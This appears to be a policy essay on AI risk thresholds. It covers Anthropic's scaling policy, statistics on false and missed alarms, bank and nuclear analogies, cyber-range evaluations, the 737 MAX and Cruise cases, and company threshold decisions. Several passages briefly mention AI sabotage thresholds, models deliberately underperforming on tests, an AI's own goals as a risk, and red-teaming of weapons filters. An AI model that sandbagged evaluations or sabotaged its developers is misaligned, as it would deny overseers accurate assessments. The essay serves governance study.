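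A combined rule is harder to write and follow than a single threshold, and someone has to decide what counts as a pattern. Complexity is the smaller of these two problems. WHO's flowchart, for example, fits on one page, and officials can stop as soon as they find a case of a listed disease. A developer that discovers its model weights were stolen would likewise not need to consider the later criteria.

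The worry about discretion is more serious. *Global Public Health Security*, an early account of the health regulations, acknowledges that each of the four questions takes "some judgment". In the test of 175 events, the investigator and the experts agreed more often on the more factual questions, with 96% agreement about travel and trade restrictions and 81% about international spread. They agreed on whether an event was unusual in only 58% of cases, and on whether it was serious in about half.

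An aggregation rule for AI should rely where it can on facts that are fairly easy to check, such as whether two incidents involved the same model and feature and occurred in the same month. Whether they belong to the same pattern of use is more open to argument. Some patterns are also invisible to developers. Gomez and Machado note that certain state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence work and journalism uncovered them.

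The regulator should decide which incidents belong together, using data that companies have to provide. The investigator in the test of WHO's rule applied the criteria strictly, and Edelstein and colleagues note that people who rely on personal judgement report fewer events. A company that would rather not report could use its own judgement to treat related incidents as separate. The regulator could presume that incidents involving the same model and the same type of harm within 30 days form one cluster, unless the developer shows that they had different causes.

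## The case for periodic judgement instead of fixed thresholds

A combined rule still depends on choosing the right thresholds in advance. Supporters of periodic judgement doubt that anyone can do this reliably for a technology that changes so quickly, and would rather reassess the overall risk every few months. The main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which began with fixed thresholds and moved towards periodic judgement in February 2026.

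### Why a fixed line may not fit the danger

Fixed thresholds work best when a model either has a dangerous ability or lacks it, but AI capabilities usually grow by degrees. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models help people with the steps needed to make a biological weapon. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82, and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so these differences may be noise, and it would be hard to defend treating 1.97 as safe and 2 as dangerous.

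Capability is also only part of the risk. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that a model able to break into a company's network without human help would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm if the public could use it freely. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, but the same model can still fall on either side of a limit, depending on who can use it and how well the safeguards work.

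A reviewer can also take into account what rival developers offer, whereas a capability threshold stays the same regardless. Holding a model back does little to reduce the total risk if a rival already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, but it may prevent the danger altogether if no rival is close.

Finally, a heavy automatic consequence can distort the assessment. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's arguments for the change was that declaring a high threshold crossed would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

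### How the policy worked at first

The original policy of September 2023 committed Anthropic to pause if safeguards were not ready, and it grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was a basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

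Anthropic hoped this would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. Both happened to some extent. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed better classifiers to detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

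Anthropic's policy was moving towards judgement well before 2026. The change log in the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), shows that version 2.0 replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement for a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also turned the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards.

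The pause also had exceptions from the start. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act.

### Anthropic's two reasons

When it released version 3.0, Anthropic said its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It applied the stricter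 safeguards as a precaution, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

A similar problem arose with AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold then in use, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

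Anthropic's other reason is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if Anthropic paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time models became this dangerous, but they had moved slowly.

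Ambiguous test results are a good reason to use judgement when deciding whether a model is dangerous. The collective action problem is a separate argument against a company promising to pause alone, and it would apply even if the tests were perfectly clear. A company could adopt periodic judgement and still commit to pausing whenever its reviewers found the risk too high.

### What version 3 put in place

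The current policy keeps four thresholds. For each, it separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons:** a model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
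| **New chemical or biological weapons:** a model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against most state hackers |
| **Sabotage:** companies rely heavily on AI that could plausibly make a later catastrophe more likely | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
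| **Automated research:** AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test models and safeguards more thoroughly | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI's own goals |

Crossing a threshold, including the one for automated research, no longer requires a pause by itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold, based on the models it expects to build.

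Anthropic publishes many of its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not binding. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough to be worth assessing, although Anthropic assessed its own performance.

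Anthropic makes its periodic judgement in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, including any that does large-scale research without human involvement. For each threat, the company sets out the evidence about its models, the safeguards, and the risk that remains, then explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

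AI can change a lot in six months, so the policy also requires separate analyses between reports. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Even a system of periodic judgement therefore needs event-based triggers between reports.

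The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too.

External review is mandatory only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers see an almost complete version of the report, may publish their disagreements, and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Staff provide another check, but since July Anthropic has only had to share the full report with 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. It attributes this change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of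 the information.

A promise to delay survives in two competitor-contingent commitments, both of which concern models that cross the automated research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The commitment lapses if it loses its lead.
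- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it does not necessarily promise a delay. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these commitments apply. The commitments may never take effect in a close race between companies that keep their best models secret.

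### The lost commitment to pause

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the assessment for GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), reacted negatively at first. Their main worry was that, without the commitment to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else, in a way that a report concluding the risk is too high but defending the release will not be. They point out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

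They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. The company did not lower any existing safeguards, and no other frontier developer was explaining its decisions in such a structured way. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. It could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

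Other critics are mainly concerned about trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it was better to abandon the commitment openly than to break it quietly, but argues that people had relied on it. When a critic complained that the original policy was vague about pausing, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Mowshowitz also notes that the only penalty for breaking such a promise was public anger. That penalty is weaker under a policy made up mostly of intentions, because the public has less to be angry about.

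Chris Painter of METR told TIME that moving away from fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. This could happen under any system of periodic review. Each report may find only slightly more risk than the last, and people who accepted the last one will find it easy to accept the next. Even a crude fixed threshold gives them a constant point of comparison.

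Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping model training while competitors went ahead would help no one, and denied that the company had made a U-turn. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the early text and staff statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement. But Thomas considers precise thresholds with automatic consequences a bad way to set safety policy, because they distort a company's priorities, and would rather have outsiders criticise the content of the Roadmap and Risk Reports.

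Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the company may still pause whenever it thinks it should. In November 2026 Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), and its chief executive announced a delay in training the next model. So judgement can lead to restraint without a threshold. But outsiders could not have required either step, and they cannot use the policy to predict the next such step.

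Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since campaigned more. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation, which include outside audits and a speed limit on self-improving AI, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

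### Common thresholds that outsiders can check

Anterola and colleagues also start from the collective action problem, but they want firmer thresholds. Companies word their thresholds differently and often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot tell whose are weaker. A company can lower its standards, release models faster and still claim to be as careful as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to do the same. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that apply to every company and that outsiders can check, though any company could set stricter ones.

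OpenAI rated GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as High for cybersecurity, which triggered extra safeguards under its policy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, did better on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so the result triggered no extra safeguards. Anthropic used its judgement and restricted access to the model anyway, but a less careful company with the same policy could have released it to everyone.

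For automated research, the proposed minimum is AI progress at five times the past trend for at least three months. That would add a year's worth of progress, as would Anthropic's threshold if progress doubled for a year. Anyone with a company's test scores could do the calculation. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, a rate of about 44 points a year. That is roughly 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, well short of five times. One weakness is that the calculation measures progress made before the new model could help with research, so the threshold may be met late.

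The researchers also propose a threshold for hacking. They could not set one for biological weapons because no existing test is widely accepted, still difficult for current models, and broad enough to cover every step from the idea to the attack. This supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity, at least in biology.

Fixed thresholds and periodic judgement could work together. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. A common threshold could determine when a developer has to face such a review, and the reviewers could then weigh the safeguards and the competition. Where no reliable test exists, as in biology, a regulator could require reviews of every frontier developer at fixed intervals. In either case, the reviewers would need the power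 to demand evidence and delay a release. No outside body yet has that power to enforce a standard shared by all companies.

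## False alarms and missed alarms

A company, regulator or outside reviewer applying a threshold has to decide how likely a danger must be to justify action. The required likelihood depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed one.

### The cost of each mistake

Let C_F be the loss from a false alarm, such as an unnecessary pause in training, and C_M the loss from a missed alarm, meaning the harm that escalating would have prevented. If the probability of danger is p, escalating has an average loss of (1 − p) × C_F, and not escalating has one of p × C_M. Escalating is therefore better when p is greater than C_F/(C_F + C_M).

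If a missed alarm and a false alarm are equally harmful, minimizing expected harm means acting when danger is more likely than not. If a missed alarm is 1,000 times as harmful, it means acting when the probability of danger reaches 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

The same evidence can justify one measure but not another. Suppose a pause costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage if the danger is real. It is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 10%. A report to a regulator might cost $10,000 in staff time and prevent only a tenth of the damage, but it is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.01%.

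Estimates of how likely AI is to cause harm are unreliable, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk may also tempt companies to produce low estimates. If the threshold is 0.1%, a true risk of 0.05% falls below it and a true risk of 0.5% exceeds it, but probably no one can tell these apart for something like a chatbot's contribution to a biological attack.

The formula may be more useful for inferring how a company weighs missed alarms against false ones. A company that estimates the danger at 1% and still refuses to pause implies that a missed alarm would do less than 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. Outsiders can dispute that ratio even if they cannot check the estimate.

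### Any one, any two or any three

Suppose a developer runs twenty tests for a dangerous ability on every new model. Each test flags a safe model 2% of the time and a dangerous model 30% of the time, and the results are independent. The developer could escalate as soon as one test flags a model, or wait until more do.

| Rule | False alarms on safe models | Missed dangerous models | Average tests before a dangerous model meets it |
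|---|---|---|---|
| **Any one** | 33% | 0.08% | 3.3 |
| **Any two** | 6% | 0.8% | 6.7 |
| **Any three** | 0.7% | 3.5% | 10 |

The averages in the last column assume that testing continues for as long as necessary, without the cap of twenty.

With "any one", the developer almost never misses a dangerous model but stops a third of the safe ones. Each test wrongly flags a safe model only 2% of the time, but the chance that all twenty clear it is 67% (0.98²⁰). With "any three", false alarms nearly disappear, but about one dangerous model in 28 gets through. If the developer runs one test a week on a model already in use, "any three" also takes longer to catch a dangerous one, ten weeks on average compared with just over three for "any one".

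The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse a missed alarm is than a false one. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous and a missed alarm is 1,000 times as bad as a false one. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per model is 0.34 under "any one", 0.14 under "any two" and 0.36 under "any three". With the same share of dangerous models, "any one" is the best of the three only if a missed alarm is more than about 3,900 times as bad as a false one, and "any three" is best only if it is less than about 190 times as bad. If one model in ten is dangerous, "any one" becomes the best rule at about 360 times.

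These figures leave out the harm that a dangerous model does while the developer waits for another test to fire, and that harm is a reason to act sooner. Even so, the added caution of a single-event threshold does not necessarily justify its false alarms, because requiring a second piece of evidence can remove most of them while adding few missed alarms.

### When the errors have a common cause

Real tests are rarely independent. Several may use the same faulty grading software, or the same instructions that fail to bring out what a model can do.

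Suppose the twenty tests fall into four groups of five, and the tests within each group always agree. Whenever one test fires, the four others in its group fire too, so the "any one" and "any three" rules give the same result. Both produce false alarms on 7.8% of safe models and miss 24% of dangerous ones. If all twenty tests always agree, they are equivalent to a single test, which produces false alarms on 2% of safe models and misses 70% of dangerous ones.

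Correlation between the tests' errors reduces false alarms under "any one", because there are fewer independent chances of error, but increases them under "any three", because one mistake can trigger all three alarms. Under both rules, correlation makes the developer miss dangerous models more often. Adding tests helps only if they can fail for different reasons.

Three harmful conversations caused by one faulty update do about three times the harm of one, but are evidence of only one fault. A rule that groups incidents by root cause, like the one in European finance, is right to add up their harm. A regulator who wants to know whether a developer's safety work is poor in general should count them once, and should worry more about three incidents with different causes.

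### Updating after every report

Incident reports accumulate over time, and a regulator who keeps checking them will eventually see an alarming pattern by chance. If each monthly check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

Sequential testing solves this by updating the evidence after each report while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to complaints about a system, such as a lender's algorithm or a medical treatment, to find groups that suffer more than their share of the harm. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users, and raises an alarm when the group is overrepresented by more than a chosen factor.

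One version of the test works like a series of bets. Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and a regulator wants an alarm if they file more than 20% of complaints. The regulator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that each complaint will come from a teenager. If the stake is always 10% of the current money, each teenager's complaint multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.9.

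If teenagers file exactly 20% of complaints, the money does not grow on average (0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1). A lucky run can still increase it, but the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however many complaints arrive and however often the regulator looks. If teenagers file half of the complaints, the money typically reaches $20 after about 26 of them. In Dai and colleagues' version, the stake adjusts as evidence comes in, and the target rises with the number of groups. The target is $290 for monitoring 29 groups with a 10% overall chance of a false alarm.

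The method was tried on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. The reports were analysed in order of arrival to find groups with more than twice their expected share. The betting test would have identified men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. A faster version, whose limit on false alarms is only approximate, would have done so on 22 February, after 34 reports. The betting test would have identified boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports in total, when vaccination of the younger boys was just beginning. These detections required a fraction of the data that researchers had originally used to find the problem.

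This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which illness and which groups mattered. A regulator watching a new chatbot would have to choose which of many possible harms to track, and would need to require stronger evidence or accept more false alarms with each one it added.

The result also depends on who reports. A group that complains more readily can trigger an alarm without suffering extra harm. Dai and colleagues deal with this by assuming a limit on over-reporting, though their mathematics does not show whether that assumption is true. If no group's ratio of reports to actual harm is more than 25% above the average, then a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must suffer at least 40% more harm than average.

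Because the test compares groups, it would also miss a chatbot that became equally harmful to everyone. Defining the groups by model version could avoid this. If 10% of conversations use a new version but 30% of complaints concern it, the test would flag the update, provided people do not complain more just because it is new.

Some systems for collecting reports need less rigour. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a project that clusters recent clinician feedback, without a sequential test, to find types of error that may affect patient safety. This approach may be enough to start an investigation, but a regulator who wants to order a product's withdrawal would be in a stronger position with a known false-alarm rate.

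### Counting a bank's bad days

Bank regulators already use a cumulative threshold whose error rates they have calculated. Large banks can use their own statistical models to work out how much capital they need against trading losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the international standards for doing this. Its *Internal models approach* requires a bank to compare each day's result with a loss that its model predicts should be exceeded on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

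The number of exceptions puts the bank in one of three zones. Up to four is green and has no consequences. Five to nine is amber, and the bank must hold extra capital that increases with each exception. Ten or more is red, where the increase is automatic and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these numbers. The table shows what would happen if supervisors rejected a model at a single cut-off.

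| Cut-off for rejecting a model | Accurate model rejected | Model with twice the proper rate of exceptions accepted | Model with three times the proper rate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 exception** | 91.9% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| **5 exceptions** | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| **7 exceptions** | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| **10 exceptions** | Under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

Rejecting a model after one exception would fail almost every accurate model, while a cut-off of ten would let through most models that badly understate the risk. The Committee says it rejected a single threshold because no number keeps both errors low. In the amber zone, supervisors should encourage the bank to provide more information about its model before they act.

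Britain's nuclear industry also has two limits with a zone between them. Koessler and colleagues report that the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

An AI regulator could copy this structure for common harms. A few more harmful conversations than expected would lead to questions, a larger excess would require extra monitoring, and a very large one could lead to a feature being withdrawn. The bank rules also count a day as an exception if the bank cannot produce the figures, so a bank cannot improve its record by losing data.

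However, the probabilities assume that the days are independent. In a market crash, one weakness in a model can produce a week of exceptions. Ten exceptions would still show that something is wrong with the model, but they might all come from the same weakness. Like other cumulative thresholds, the method also suits only tolerable harms, so it is unsuitable for the theft of model weights.

### One success on the cyber range

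Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for hacking that uses statistics differently. It relies on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. A model would need stricter safeguards if its rate of completing the whole attack is "distinguishable from zero" over a preset number of attempts. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

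Formally, the threshold is met when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. This rule looks cumulative, but it is a single-event threshold because one success is enough to meet it. The researchers use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is zero if a model never succeeds and above zero if it succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The outcome can therefore depend on "a single noisy draw", which the researchers intended the rule to prevent.

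Setting the threshold at a single success may be reasonable, because a model that cannot complete the attack never will, so one genuine success proves that the true rate is above zero. The researchers also have good reason to choose this threshold, since no model had completed the attack before 2026 and any higher figure, such as 5%, would be harder to defend.

The weakness of a ten-attempt test is missed alarms. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95¹⁰), and a model with a 20% rate has about a one in nine chance. The paper lists models that failed all ten attempts as having a success rate below 5%, but ten failures are consistent with a true rate of up to about 26%.

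Running more attempts would reduce missed alarms, assuming the model is not deliberately underperforming. With 59 attempts, a model with a 5% success rate per attempt would be missed only about 5% of the time. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85, so 59 attempts would cost about $5,000, far less than the damage a missed model could do.

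| Model | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | August 2024 | 1.7, with a tenth of the budget | 0 of 10 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| **GPT-5.3 Codex** | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| **GPT-5.5** | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |
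| **Kimi K3** | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The figures for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart. The other figures come from Anterola and colleagues.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have met the threshold, although only OpenAI's own policy required safeguards at the time. The exact scores are less certain than they appear in the table. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives GPT-5.5 three completions out of ten, and Mythos Preview managed only three in an earlier version. Both models meet a threshold of one success whichever figures are right. If the lower end of the interval had to exceed 5%, a model would need three completions out of ten, and whether GPT-5.5 met the threshold would depend on whose test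 counted.

Kimi K3 is the hardest case. It got about as far as Opus 4.6 on average, but it completed the attack once and Opus 4.6 never did, so only Kimi K3 meets the threshold. If both had a true success rate of 5%, there would be an almost 50% chance that only one of them would meet the threshold. According to the joint evaluation, Kimi K3 is significantly weaker than the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps.

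Treating Kimi K3's result as a false alarm would still be a mistake. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. Its developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish the weights, after which nobody can withdraw the model or make users keep its safeguards. An irreversible release justifies acting on weaker evidence. But The Last Ones has no active defenders, doesn't penalize triggering security alerts and includes a deliberate route to the target, so completing it is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-protected company.

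Most of that objection no longer applies to later models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Under the same statistical method, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74%.

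That calculation accounts for chance but not for errors in the setup. The models ran with their safeguards switched off, and a misconfiguration gave them extra starting access. Such a flaw can affect every run, so repeating the test does not remove it. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is too wide for chance to explain, but it is less clear how either Astra model would perform without the extra access.

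The result also shows how quickly a fixed test can lose its value. A threshold at one completion of The Last Ones separated the most dangerous models from the rest in April 2026. By July, four closed models and one open one had met it. Anterola and colleagues partly anticipated this by proposing a series of thresholds, the highest for unaided attacks on hardened targets. Zero Energy could serve as a test for that level, but it took five months to build and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. Regulators who rely on such thresholds would need the next test ready before the current one stops distinguishing between models.

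### The 737 MAX and Cruise

Regulators faced the same choice in two transport cases. One regulator left an aircraft in service after a fatal crash, while in the other case a company's driverless cars were taken off the road after a single crash.

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

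In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. A congressional committee published the estimate a year later. According to the committee's chairman, it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds.

On 10 March 2019, the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes. It lifted the grounding in November 2020.

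The estimate was already alarming by aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 450 million hours. At that limit, the expected number of crashes from such a failure would be about 0.45, compared with the estimated 15. However, only a few hundred of the aircraft were flying in late 2018, so the risk over the next few months looked much smaller than the lifetime figure, and the FAA relied on pilots to keep it low until Boeing had finished.

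One argument Koessler and colleagues give for risk thresholds is that they make organisations act on their own estimates. The FAA had an estimate but no rule that required it to ground the aircraft at a given level of risk. Waiting did not avoid the cost of a grounding, because the FAA grounded the aircraft anyway after another 157 people died.

The second case began on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing a risk to the public. It also accused Cruise of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, which Cruise denied.

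Two days later, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Cruise estimated in its recall notice that, without the change, a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is a low rate, but Cruise had an interest in a low figure and had driven only about five million driverless miles. Cruise never recovered its position after the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

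The October crash was the main reason for the suspension, but not the only one. In August 2023 the same department had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. The dispute over the video also gave officials reason to distrust the company's account of its own safety. The October crash met a single-event threshold, but earlier events had probably lowered that threshold.

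In both the Cruise and 737 MAX cases, one crash was stronger evidence than it would have been with a human at fault. When a human driver drags a pedestrian, regulators learn little about other drivers. But every Cruise car ran the same software, so any of them might have dragged a pedestrian in the same situation, and every 737 MAX had the software that brought down the Lion Air flight. Millions of users may likewise rely on identical copies of an AI model. If an investigation finds that the model itself caused a failure, the regulator has learned something about every copy and does not need a second incident to establish a pattern.

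The cases also suggest intermediate measures. California could have suspended only the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian, by requiring Cruise's cars to remain stopped after a collision until a person had checked the scene. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX briefly while it tested whether ordinary crews could follow the directive. Either measure would have done less harm than what followed.

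The FAA's mistake is much easier to recognise than any mistake California may have made. The second crash proved that leaving the aircraft in service was dangerous, but once Cruise's cars were off the road, nobody could observe how many people they would have injured. The same uncertainty affects precautions for AI, including the safeguards against biological weapons that Anthropic adopted in 2025. Regulators who judge thresholds only by visible failures will therefore notice missed alarms more readily than false ones, and may set thresholds too low.

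## What company safety policies show about thresholds in use

Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have applied their own thresholds to real models, often without enough evidence to be sure whether a model had crossed one. The table lists some of their most important decisions. "Suspected" means the company could not rule out the danger and took precautions.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Decision | What followed |
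|---|---|---|---|---|
| **May 2025** | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon | Suspected | ASL-3 safeguards |
| **By June 2025** | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Significant help with cyberattacks | Early warning | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards |
| **July 2025** | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High, biology and chemistry | Suspected | Extra safeguards before release |
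| **August 2025** | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction | Early warning | Extra safeguards |
| **February 2026** | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | High, cybersecurity | Suspected | Filters, and vetted access for security work |
| **February 2026** | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Replaces an entry-level AI researcher | Not met | Risk rated very low |
| **August–September 2026** | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cybersecurity | Suspected, then met | Tighter security, pauses in some training |
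| **September 2026** | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Known weapons; new weapons | Met; not met, with some uncertainty | Same biological safeguards as the previous version |
| **November 2026** | Future models (Anthropic) | AI progress doubles | Met, by forecast | A promise of further reports |

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold as an early warning below each of its critical capability levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without extra safeguards. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, Google thought a later version could reach the critical level within months.

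Anthropic and OpenAI have applied full safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its users, and for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model.

Two of these suspicions later became findings. OpenAI took 25 days to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold. Anthropic took longer to reach a finding on known chemical and biological weapons, and that finding concerned a later model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make such a weapon.

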